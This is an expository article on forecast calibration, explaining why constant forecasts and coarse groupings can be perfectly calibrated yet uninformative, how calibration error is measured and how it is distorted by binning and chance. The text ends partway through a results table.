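# What Calibration Does Not Guarantee: Constant Forecasts and Errors in Subgroups

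## What calibration means and what it is good for

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities that a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A weather service that announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days is calibrated on those days if rain falls on about thirty of them. The forecaster can be a person, a written rule or a computer model, as long as it gives each case a probability, called the forecast, of some event such as rain tomorrow or a heart attack within ten years.

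Nobody can check the calibration of a single forecast, because a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and a dry day. Calibration only makes sense for many forecasts together, so the result of a check depends a lot on which forecasts one groups.

### From rain forecasts to a definition

Suppose each case has recorded features X, such as temperature and air pressure for a day, or age and blood pressure for a patient. The outcome Y equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster looks at X and states a forecast p(X) between 0 and 1. E[Y] is the average of Y over all cases, and E[Y | condition] is the average over only the cases that meet the condition. Since Y is always 1 or 0, E[Y] is the share of all cases in which the event happens, which is called the base rate.

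The true risk, r(X) = E[Y | X], is the probability of the event given everything recorded about the case. Nobody observes it. If rain falls on 40% of all days with a given temperature and pressure, and X records only those two variables, the true risk on such a day is 40%, whatever the forecast. The true risk depends on which variables X includes. If X also included humidity, the same days might split into groups with quite different risks.

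Some statisticians distrust the notion of a true risk. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, doubted that anyone could pick out a set of days identical in all relevant respects, or that two forecasters would agree on which days to pick. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that every probability, even that of a fair die, depends on a choice of what to look at. Höltgen's medical example is the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors quoted to Angelina Jolie. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation, and doctors who sorted women into other categories could have reached a different number. The definitions here only require fixing X and treating the true risk as an average over cases with the same X.

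Ideally a forecaster would state the true risk every time. Calibration asks for less. Call the set of all cases that receive the same forecast a score level. A forecaster is calibrated if, at every score level, the event happens as often as the forecast says. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write this as

E[Y | p(X) = v] = v, for every forecast v that the forecaster gives.

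A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on 60% of the days with a forecast of 60%, on 10% of the days with a forecast of 10%, and so on. A forecaster who states the true risk is calibrated, but others can be too. Gopalan and Hu point out that one calibrated forecaster may put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and another at 30% without contradiction. Each number is how often it rains on the days that forecaster groups with tomorrow, and the two forecasters group days differently.

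A much weaker condition is that the average forecast equals the base rate, E[p(X)] = E[Y]. Medical statisticians call this calibration in the large. Every calibrated forecaster satisfies it, because forecasts that are right at each score level are also right on average across the levels. But a forecaster can satisfy it and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days, and a forecaster says 10% on 50 of the days and 50% on the other 50. The average forecast is 30%, so the forecaster is calibrated in the large, even if 25 of the rainy days fall among the "10%" days and only 5 among the "50%" days. In that case it rained on 50% of the "10%" days and 10% of the "50%" days, so swapping the two forecasts would have made them more accurate.

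People who report "good calibration" may mean either of these things, or something in between. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, arrange the possibilities for medical risk models in four steps of increasing strictness:

- Mean calibration is calibration in the large.
- Weak calibration adds that the forecasts are, overall, neither too extreme nor too timid.
- Moderate calibration is the score-level definition above.
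- Strong calibration requires the forecast to match the observed frequency for every combination of recorded features, which amounts to knowing the true risk. They call it utopian.

Höltgen treats the steps as versions of one condition. Forecasts are calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events in that set. The condition gives calibration in the large when the set contains all cases, and calibration proper when it holds for the cases at each score level. The set could equally be patients over seventy, or days in September.

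From here on, marginal calibration means calibration at every score level over the whole population, without checking subgroups separately. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use the term differently. They study forecasts of continuous quantities such as wind speed, where each forecast is a whole probability distribution, and they call a forecaster marginally calibrated if the long-run average of the forecast distributions equals the long-run average of the true distributions. For a yes-or-no event, their condition reduces to calibration in the large.

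### The Brier score

Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts. To grade forecasts one at a time, statisticians use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The best known is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast of rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. A forecaster's score is the average over all cases, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

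Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from announcing something other than what they believed because the announcement would score better. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice today's.) A small calculation shows why the formula works. Say a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 30%. The scores this forecaster should expect are:

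| Stated forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0% | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30 |

In general, stating q gives an expected score of 0.21 + (q − 0.3)², which is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 0.3. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) defines a scoring rule as proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than one's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper.

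The same algebra works with the true risk in place of the belief. Averaged over all cases, the expected Brier score is the mean squared distance between forecast and true risk, plus a remainder that comes from chance alone and that no forecaster using X can remove. Only the sum can be computed from the record. Gopalan and Hu note that a large squared error may mean either that the events are close to coin flips or that they follow a pattern too complicated for the forecaster to pick up.

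### Taking a forecast at face value

Gopalan and Hu use the example of an umbrella to show how a calibrated forecast helps someone who has to act on it. Carrying the umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and leaving it at home on a wet day has a loss of 0.9. The other two combinations have no loss. If the probability of rain is r, carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.1 × (1 − r), and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.9 × r. The two are equal at r = 0.1, so the sensible policy is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%.

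That policy assumes one knows the true risk. Most people only have the forecast, which may be some way off on any given day. Should they use a different threshold to be safe?

Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and being without one on a rainy day has a loss of 0.9. If the forecaster is calibrated, no rule for choosing an action from the forecast has a lower expected loss than carrying the umbrella when the forecast is above 10%. For example, it rains on 30 of 100 days with a forecast of 30%. Carrying the umbrella on all of these days gives a total loss of 70 × 0.1 = 7, and leaving it at home gives 30 × 0.9 = 27. On 100 days with a forecast of 5%, carrying it gives a loss of 9.5 and leaving it gives 4.5. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) contains the same result for losses in general. The forecaster therefore does not need to know what anyone will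 use the forecast for. Somebody deciding whether to move a party indoors has different losses and therefore a different threshold, but can also take the same forecasts at face value.

Taking forecasts at face value can lead to bad decisions if they aren't calibrated. Suppose it rains on 20 of the 100 days with a forecast of 5%. Someone who trusts the forecast leaves the umbrella at home and loses 18, but would have lost only 8 by carrying it.

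This mistake can have more serious consequences in medicine. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two models that predict a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The models were almost equally good at ranking patients. A patient who went on to have the disease had received a higher forecast than one who did not with probability 0.771 under QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 under NICE Framingham. But QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With the traditional rule of intervening at a forecast of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206, nearly twice as many, despite its slightly better ranking.

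The face-value property holds only if the person deciding knows nothing relevant beyond the forecast. Suppose that a barometer in the hall separates the 100 days with a forecast of 30% into 50 days on which it never rains and 50 on which it rains 60% of the time. The forecast is as calibrated as before, but someone who also reads the barometer leaves the umbrella at home on the 50 days without rain, carries it on the rest, and loses 20 × 0.1 = 2 in total instead of 7. Gopalan and Hu correctly say that a user of calibrated forecasts suffers the same expected loss as if the forecasts were the true risks, but this is easy to misread. The loss of 7 is what one would expect if the risk really were 30% on each of those days, not what a person who knows the actual risks would lose.

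Jessica Hullman (2024) remarks on a statistics blog that the result is nearly a tautology if we assume the user decides from the forecast alone. People often give a model's forecasts to a doctor because they expect the doctor to know something the model does not. That seems right, and it narrows the guarantee considerably. The guarantee still covers many cases, since most people who check the chance of rain have little information besides the forecast.

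### Where the idea comes from

Meteorologists were the first to study calibration. *The Early History of Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) traces weather forecasts with odds or probabilities back more than 200 years, though historians used to credit W. E. Cooke with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, in 1906. By 1950 Brier was comparing forecast probabilities with observed frequencies. In one series of 85 rain forecasts, rain fell in only half of the cases with a forecast of 80% or more, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), this gave meteorology very large sets of probability forecasts that people had evaluated in detail, which no other field had.

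Dawid brought calibration into the foundations of statistics. He cited evidence that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated, and then proved a theorem about forecasters whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Such forecasters must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run, however badly calibrated they have been so far. No realistic forecaster is that confident, so Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for the theory that rational belief means obeying the laws of probability.

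Van Calster and colleagues complain that medical researchers check the calibration of risk models far less often than they check how well the models rank patients. In machine learning, interest in calibration grew after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as they made fewer classification errors, and that a simple rescaling of their outputs largely fixed the problem. Current language models differ widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about as often as its stated confidence implied, while the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite barely changed with the confidence it stated.

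Calibration is nevertheless a weak guarantee. A constant forecast, which assigns the base rate to every case, is calibrated but does not distinguish between cases. Forecasts can also be calibrated over a whole population but badly wrong for a recognisable part of it, such as patients with a particular medical history.

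## Why a forecaster who always states the average is calibrated

Suppose it rains on 30% of the days in some town, and a forecaster there announces a 30% chance of rain every day. Dawid remarked in 1982 that such a forecaster is calibrated. This is because every case receives the same forecast, so the only score level contains the whole population. The event happens at the base rate in that population, and the base rate is the number the forecaster states.

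The forecaster has not looked at the temperature, the air pressure or anything else in X. To be calibrated, a constant forecaster only has to get the base rate right. Someone who says 70% every day in the same town, where the base rate is 30%, is off by 40 percentage points at the only score level they use.

### Sorting cases into cells

The proof also works for smaller groups. Suppose a forecaster sorts the cases into cells by any rule that uses the recorded features, and forecasts for every case the share of its cell's cases in which the event happens. If the cells all have different shares, each cell is its own score level, and the forecast there is right by construction. If two cells have the same share, they form one score level, but their combined share is still the same, so the forecaster is calibrated in both cases.

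A forecaster can sort days by something that helps predict rain, such as air pressure, or by something that doesn't, such as the day of the week. If it rains on about 30% of Mondays, about 30% of Thursdays, and so on, a forecaster who states the average for each day of the week will give forecasts that are nearly constant but still calibrated.

Conversely, every calibrated forecaster states the means of some set of cells. If the cases that receive the same score form a cell, then calibration means, by definition, that each score equals the mean of its cell. Choosing a calibrated forecaster therefore amounts to choosing how to sort the cases, since the sorting determines all the forecasts.

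Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as sorting days into bins and then labelling each bin with a probability. A forecaster is calibrated if each label matches the share of days in its bin on which it rains, and its knowledge of the weather shows in how it sorts the days. If it rains on only 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, changing the label to 40% repairs the calibration without moving any day to another bin. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, state that a forecaster is calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its forecasts would improve its expected score under any proper scoring rule. A forecaster that always states the average puts every day in one bin with the correct label, so it is calibrated, and it could improve its expected score only by sorting the days into more bins.

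Putting everybody in one cell gives the constant forecast, while using a separate cell for every combination of recorded features gives the true risk. All other calibrated forecasters using the same features fall between these two extremes, and knowing that a forecaster is calibrated is not enough to determine where it falls.

### Four calibrated forecasters in one clinic

Imagine a clinic with 1,000 patients. The event to forecast is a hospital stay within the next year. The clinic records only whether a patient is younger or older and whether a blood test has found a certain marker.

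| Group | Patients | True risk | Patients who go to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no marker | 600 | 0.10 | 60 |
| Younger, marker | 200 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Older, no marker | 100 | 0.45 | 45 |
| Older, marker | 100 | 0.95 | 95 |
| All | 1,000 | | 300 |

To keep chance out of the example, we assume that the share of patients in each group who go to hospital exactly equals that group's true risk. The base rate is then 300 out of 1,000, or 0.30.

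Four forecasters work at this clinic. One gives everybody the base rate, one looks only at age, one looks only at the marker, and one knows the true risk. Their forecasts are:

| Forecaster | Younger, no marker | Younger, marker | Older, no marker | Older, marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Age only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Marker only | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
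| True risk | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

All four forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The age-only forecaster gives 800 younger patients a probability of 0.20, and 160 of them go to hospital. It gives 200 older patients 0.70, and 140 of them go. The marker-only forecaster gives 700 patients 0.15, and 105 of them go to hospital. It gives the other 300 patients 0.65, and 195 of them go. The constant forecaster's probability matches the share of all 1,000 patients who go to hospital, and the fourth forecaster's probabilities match the share in each of the four groups.

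The four forecasters give an older patient without the marker risks of 30%, 70%, 15% and 45%. A patient who is told only that the forecaster is calibrated cannot tell which of these numbers to expect. The forecasters also have very different Brier scores, even though all four are calibrated.

A forecaster who knows only age and marker has to choose a number for each of the four groups. There are infinitely many ways to do that, but only fifteen are calibrated, one for each way of dividing the four groups into cells. Some of the fifteen give lower forecasts to patients at higher risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the younger patients without the marker in one cell with the older patients who have it, and everyone else in a second cell. The forecasts are then 22% for the first cell (155 of 700 patients) and 48% for the second (145 of 300). This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives the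 lower forecast to the patients with a true risk of 95%.

### Estimating the average from past cases

The clinic's forecasters knew the shares in advance, but a real forecaster has to estimate them. This is easy if past and future cases are independent draws from the same population. Burhanpurkar, Deng and colleagues (2021) note in *Scaffolding Sets* that someone who always states the average of m past outcomes is calibrated up to an error of order 1/√m, without using any feature of the new case. With a base rate of 30%, the typical error is 4.6 percentage points after 100 past patients and 1.4 points after 1,000.

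The forecaster can be calibrated even if the days are not independent. Dawid considers a forecaster who has seen r rainy days among the first n and states (r + 1)/(n + 2) for the next day. The forecast starts at 50% and is 33% after three rainy days out of ten. If the share of rainy days approaches a limit, the forecasts approach the same limit. Nearly all of them are then close to it, so they are calibrated in the long run if one counts nearly equal forecasts as the same. For example, if it rains strictly every other day, the forecasts approach 50% and are calibrated, although the forecaster never notices the pattern.

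The method fails if the share never settles. Suppose wet and dry spells alternate, and each spell is ten times as long as the one before. The running average falls from about 91% to about 9% during each dry spell and climbs back during the next wet one, so it passes through 50% in every spell. Each spell contributes about ten times as many days with a forecast near 50% as the spell before it. As a result, the share of those days on which it rained is about 9% at the end of a dry spell and rises to about 91% by the end of the next wet one.

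### A sequence that defeats any predictable forecaster

No rule, however clever, can keep a forecaster calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes if the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability. Dawid had thought such a rule "doubtful although not impossible", and Oakes (1985) ruled it out in a one-page paper, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*.

Oakes's argument applies to any deterministic forecaster, one whose next forecast follows from the past by a fixed rule. An opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather can work out the next forecast and then make it rain with a different probability. In Oakes's version, a forecast of 30% leads to rain with probability 80%, and a forecast of 70% leads to rain with probability 30%. Because the opponent's probability never equals the forecast, no forecast value that the forecaster keeps using can match how often it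 rains after that forecast.

Dawid, commenting on Oakes's paper, used a simpler version in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace this idea back at least to Putnam in 1963. At every score level below 50%, the event always happens, so the forecast is more than 50 percentage points too low. At every other score level, the event never happens, so the forecast is at least 50 points too high. The calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency, with each score level weighted by its number of cases, so it is always at least 50 points.

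Because the forecaster is predictable, the opponent can write down the whole sequence of outcomes beforehand, without waiting to see the forecasts. A second forecaster who knew how the opponent chose that sequence could forecast it perfectly, but would be just as predictable, so a different sequence would defeat them.

### Calibration without any knowledge

The opponent's trick depends on knowing the forecast before choosing the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a randomised forecasting procedure can defeat it. The procedure's calibration error shrinks towards zero on every sequence of outcomes, although the forecaster knows nothing about the process that generates them. The opponent may know the procedure and all past forecasts and outcomes, but may not see the forecast drawn for today.

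Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that the technical report came out in 1991 and that several journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true". By 1995, Hart had found a short proof. It treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster wants a low calibration error and the opponent wants a high one. For an error of at most 10 points over 1,000 days, the proof goes as follows.

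1. Make the game finite. The forecaster may only use the ten forecasts 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and the game ends after 1,000 days. Each side then has a finite (though enormous) number of possible strategies, and either side may choose among them at random.
2. Suppose for a moment that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including any randomising in it, but not how the opponent's dice will fall. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of rain for each day, given everything that has happened so far, and announce the nearest of the ten forecasts. Rounding shifts no forecast by more than 5 points.
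3. Chance adds a second error. If the forecaster uses each of the ten forecasts on about 100 days, the number of rainy days at each one typically strays from its expected value by no more than about 5, which is another 5 points. Hart shows that uneven use of the ten forecasts does not make the average worse. The expected calibration error is therefore at most 10 points.
4. Now drop the assumption that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which both sides can randomise. Whatever a player could secure by replying to a known randomised strategy, the player can also secure with a single randomised strategy chosen in advance. So one strategy keeps the expected calibration error at or below 10 points against every opponent.

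The last step is surprising because, in general, having a good reply to each opponent does not imply having one strategy that is good against all of them. Such a strategy does exist in a simple game where two players each show a coin and the first wins if the coins match. If the first player knows how often the second shows heads, they can choose a reply that wins at least half the time. Without knowing this, they can still win half the time by tossing their coin. But a player who has to follow a predictable rule can lose every round.

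Hart's proof shows that a suitable strategy exists without constructing it. Other researchers have found explicit procedures, and Hart says the simplest is in an earlier paper with Foster, *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021). To see how hedging can work, suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 10%, and so far there have been 3 too many rainy days at the forecast "40%" and 1 too few at "50%". The forecaster now announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Rain would make the first record worse and the second better, and a dry day would do the opposite. The expected harm and benefit, measured by the squares of the surpluses and deficits, nearly cancel whichever weather the opponent picks.

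Such a pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists unless some forecast has a perfect record, in which case the forecaster can use that one. There can't be too few rainy days at "0%" or too many at "100%", so somewhere in between, a forecast with too many rainy days must be next to a higher one with too few. The forecaster can do all this without knowing what causes rain.

### How long it takes

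Hart's argument shows that the expected calibration error can be kept to at most 1/N after N³ rounds. With one forecast a day, guaranteeing an expected error of at most 10 percentage points takes 1,000 days, and lowering that limit to 1 point takes a million days, or about 2,700 years. By comparison, if cases are independent and have a base rate of 30%, the average of a million past cases is typically off by only about 0.05 points.

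Researchers usually quote the total error, which is the calibration error multiplied by the number of rounds T. Foster and Vohra's bound on the total is of order $T^{2/3}$, and nobody improved the exponent for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues (2024) lowered it by a small, unspecified amount in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. Like Hart's, their proof did not supply a practical algorithm. Zhang (2026) supplied one in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, though its number of computing steps grows roughly as $T^{3.5}$. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.663.

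Even independent tosses of a fair coin force any forecaster to have a total error of order √T, an exponent of 0.5. Qiao and Valiant raised this lower bound to 0.528 in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to about 0.544, with an opponent who fixes all the outcomes in advance. The best possible exponent is therefore between 0.544 and 0.663. Ignoring constant factors, these exponents correspond to calibration errors of about 0.2 and 0.95 percentage points over a million rounds. The improvement on Foster and Vohra's exponent reduces the error by only about 0.05 points over the same number of rounds, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

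The need for randomness comes partly from treating forecasts of 49% and 50% as entirely different. Suppose a predictable forecaster alternates between the two, and the opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below one half. It then rains on every 49% day and no 50% day, so the calibration error is about 50 points. But changing every 49% to 50% would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. One can therefore measure miscalibration by how far the forecasts would have to move, in total, to become calibrated. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, report that a known deterministic procedure keeps this distance below 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T rounds, which is an average of about 2 points per forecast over 10,000 rounds. A predictable forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can therefore do well by this more forgiving measure. Ji and Gu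 also prove that no forecaster, randomised or not, can guarantee a distance that grows more slowly than √T.

### What passing the test shows about the forecaster

A good calibration record does not show that the forecaster knows anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra say in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011) that calibration cannot distinguish a forecaster with no knowledge of meteorology from one who knows the actual probabilities.

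Other tests also have this problem. The same paper presents a theorem by Sandroni about any test that gives a result after a fixed number of rounds and almost never fails a forecaster who states the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows the test but not the true probabilities can also pass it with high probability, whatever the sequence of outcomes. As in Hart's argument, a forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could pass by stating the true probabilities, so by a minimax theorem one randomised strategy passes against all opponents.

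These results hold only if the ignorant forecaster learns each outcome, or at least a steady supply of outcomes, before making further forecasts. Many forecasters don't. Someone who estimates the ten-year risk of heart disease for 1,000 patients in one afternoon learns none of the outcomes before finishing. If those forecasts turn out to be calibrated, the forecaster probably knew at least the base rate, or was lucky.

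The theorems show that an ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test, but not how many of the forecasters who pass are ignorant. Most weather forecasters are trying to predict the weather, and Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster who ran one of the guaranteed procedures would have to ignore whatever they knew about it. If a calibrated forecaster said 5% on many days and 90% on many others, it rained eighteen times as often on the second set of days, so the forecasts were informative on that record, however the forecaster arrived at them.

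Some forecasters are poorly calibrated. Foster and Vohra (2011) quote Philip Tetlock's figures on pundits who made ten-year forecasts about politics and the economy between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. A constant forecaster who knew only how rarely such scenarios come true would have been much better calibrated than either group.

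A well-informed forecaster can also fail the calibration test. Foster and Hart give the example of weather that alternates between rain and sunshine, with a forecaster who states a 75% chance of rain before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one. Both forecasts are off by 25 percentage points, but anyone who has followed them for a week can tell from each one whether it will rain.

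## Measuring calibration on a finite record

The definition of calibration uses averages over all cases, but anyone who checks a forecaster has only a finite record of forecasts and outcomes. Chance will produce gaps between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies in such a record, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

The record should contain only cases that were not used to build the forecaster. Someone who sorts patients into cells and forecasts each cell's average outcome is always perfectly calibrated on the patients used to compute those averages. With one patient per cell, every forecast is 0% or 100% and correct for that patient, but the forecasts may be useless for next year's patients.

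### The reliability diagram and the calibration error

Suppose the clinic tries out a computer model on 1,000 new patients. The model rarely gives two patients exactly the same forecast, so nearly every score level contains one patient, and the observed frequency there is either 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to group similar forecasts:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, for example five bins of equal width.
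2. In each bin, compute the average forecast and the share of patients who went to hospital.
3. Plot the share against the average forecast, and note the number of patients next to each point. This plot is called a reliability diagram. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.
4. Multiply the gap in each bin by the bin's share of all patients, and add up the results. The sum is the measured calibration error, or ECE (for "expected calibration error").

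The clinic's record might look like this:

| Bin | Patients | Average forecast | Went to hospital | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 58 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 46 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 76 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.05, so the forecasts are off by 5 percentage points on average. The model's low forecasts are too low and its high ones are too high.

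The number of patients in each bin helps determine whether chance could explain a gap between the forecast and the observed rate. If 100 patients each have a 50% risk of going to hospital, the number who go typically differs from 50 by about 5, so 46 is unremarkable. If each has a 90% risk, the count typically differs from 90 by only about 3, so 76 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Choosing the bins

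In a wide bin, forecasts that are too high can cancel forecasts that are too low. With a single bin, the clinic's ECE would be only 0.01, because the average forecast is 0.31 and the base rate is 0.30. Narrow bins avoid this cancellation but contain few cases, so their gaps are mostly due to chance. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves that narrow bins have a "noise floor". If the bins shrink as the record grows, so that the number of cases in each stays limited, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster never approaches zero.

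Small changes to the bins can greatly change a reliability diagram. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) used 9, 10 and 11 bins for the same daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over three months of 2016, and got drastically different diagrams. Bins with equal numbers of cases don't solve the problem, because many cases often share the same forecast value at a bin boundary.

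Gopalan and Hu describe an extreme case in which the event never happens for half of the forecasts, all just below 50%, and always happens for the other half, all just above 50%. With an even number of equal-width bins, a boundary falls at 50%, so the ECE is almost 0.5. With an odd number, all the forecasts fall into the middle bin and the ECE is 0.

There are three main alternatives to fixed bins.

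**Isotonic regression** sets the bins from the data. It starts with each distinct forecast in its own bin, in increasing order, then merges neighboring bins wherever the event happened more often in the lower one, until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. For a leading European weather model's forecasts for Niamey, this method put all forecasts from 17% to 38% into one bin, where it rained on 12.5% of days, and all those from 40% to 81% into another, where it rained on 48%. Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's diagram would stray by chance.

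The method has no settings to adjust, but it assumes that higher forecasts go with higher risks. For the forecaster described earlier, it rained on 50% of the "10%" days and 10% of the "50%" days. Isotonic regression merges all these days into one bin with a frequency of 30%, so the diagram shows gaps of 20 points where the real gaps are 40. Dimitriadis and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that practitioners routinely dismiss falling frequencies as artefacts. Dismissing them is reasonable for most forecasters, but it would hide the errors of a forecaster whose higher forecasts go with lower risks.

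**Smooth calibration error** is designed not to jump when forecasts change slightly. The calculation multiplies each case's outcome minus forecast by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the forecast, then averages over all cases. The error is the largest average that any permitted choice of weights can produce. If all weights were permitted, this would be the ECE, with a weight of 1 wherever the forecasts are too low and −1 wherever they are too high. Smooth calibration error only permits weights that change no faster than the forecast does. Forecasts of 49% and 50% must then have nearly the same weight, so opposite errors at the two values cancel. Gopalan and Hu show that moving the forecasts by an average of one percentage point changes the smooth calibration error by at most two points. Smooth calibration error is harder to interpret than an average gap.

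**Cumulative differences** also avoid bins. One sorts the cases from the lowest forecast to the highest, keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast, and divides it by the number of cases. When this total is plotted, a flat stretch means good calibration, and the slope of any other stretch is the average gap there. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend measuring miscalibration by the distance between the highest and lowest points. For the clinic's model, judging by the totals at the ends of the bins, the line rises to 0.020 and then falls to −0.010, a distance of 0.030. Chance alone would produce about 0.019 if these forecasts were calibrated. This measure can still jump. For the forecaster who alternates between 49% and 50% and always gives the worse of the two, the distance is about 0.25.

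### Why chance favours forecasters who use few values

Imagine two perfectly calibrated forecasters with 1,000 cases each. One uses the ten forecasts 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 equally often. The other always forecasts 0.5, the true base rate. Both have a true calibration error of zero, but their measured errors will differ.

If n cases share a forecast p and p is correct, the expected gap between p and the observed frequency is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The first forecaster has 100 cases at each value, so the expected gap is about 0.04 at a forecast of 0.45 and 0.017 at 0.05. Averaging over the ten values gives an expected ECE of about 0.032. The second forecaster has all 1,000 cases at one value and an expected ECE of about 0.013. The first forecaster therefore looks two and a half times as badly calibrated as the second, even though only the first tells the cases apart.

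In general, a well-informed forecaster whose n cases are spread over m bins has a chance error of order √(m/n), while a constant forecaster's is of order 1/√n (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*).

One can estimate how much of a measured ECE is due to chance by simulating outcomes. A computer draws each case's outcome at random, with the forecast as its probability, then recomputes the ECE, and repeats this many times. For the clinic's model, the simulated ECE would be about 0.02, so chance cannot explain all of the measured 0.05.

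A constant forecast has an advantage even when chance plays no part. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that replacing every forecast in a record with the average forecast never increases the ECE, the smooth calibration error or any other calibration measure known before that paper. For example, the clinic's forecasts were too low by 20 patients in one bin and too high by 2, 4, 10 and 14 in the other four. The ECE adds these errors regardless of direction, which gives 50 out of 1,000, or 0.05. If every patient receives the average forecast of 0.31, the errors partly cancel, leaving 10 out of 1,000. The ECE falls to 0.01, but the forecasts no longer distinguish patients at high risk from those at low risk.

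### Replacing every confidence by the mean

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this with a widely used vision transformer, a type of neural network that classifies images. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, the network assigns a probability to every class. The class with the highest probability is its answer, and that probability is its confidence. The confidence is treated as a forecast of whether the answer is right.

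They set aside 10,000 images for adjusting the network's confidences and kept 40,000 for testing. In a trick they call mean replacement, they used the network's accuracy on the 10,000 images as its confidence for every test image. They kept its predicted classes unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes.

They compared this with the untreated network and three standard corrections. Temperature scaling divides all the network's raw scores by one number, chosen using the 10,000 images. Histogram binning and isotonic regression replace the network's probabilities with frequencies observed on those images. The table gives accuracy in per cent and all other measures multiplied by 100. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better.

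| Treatment | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
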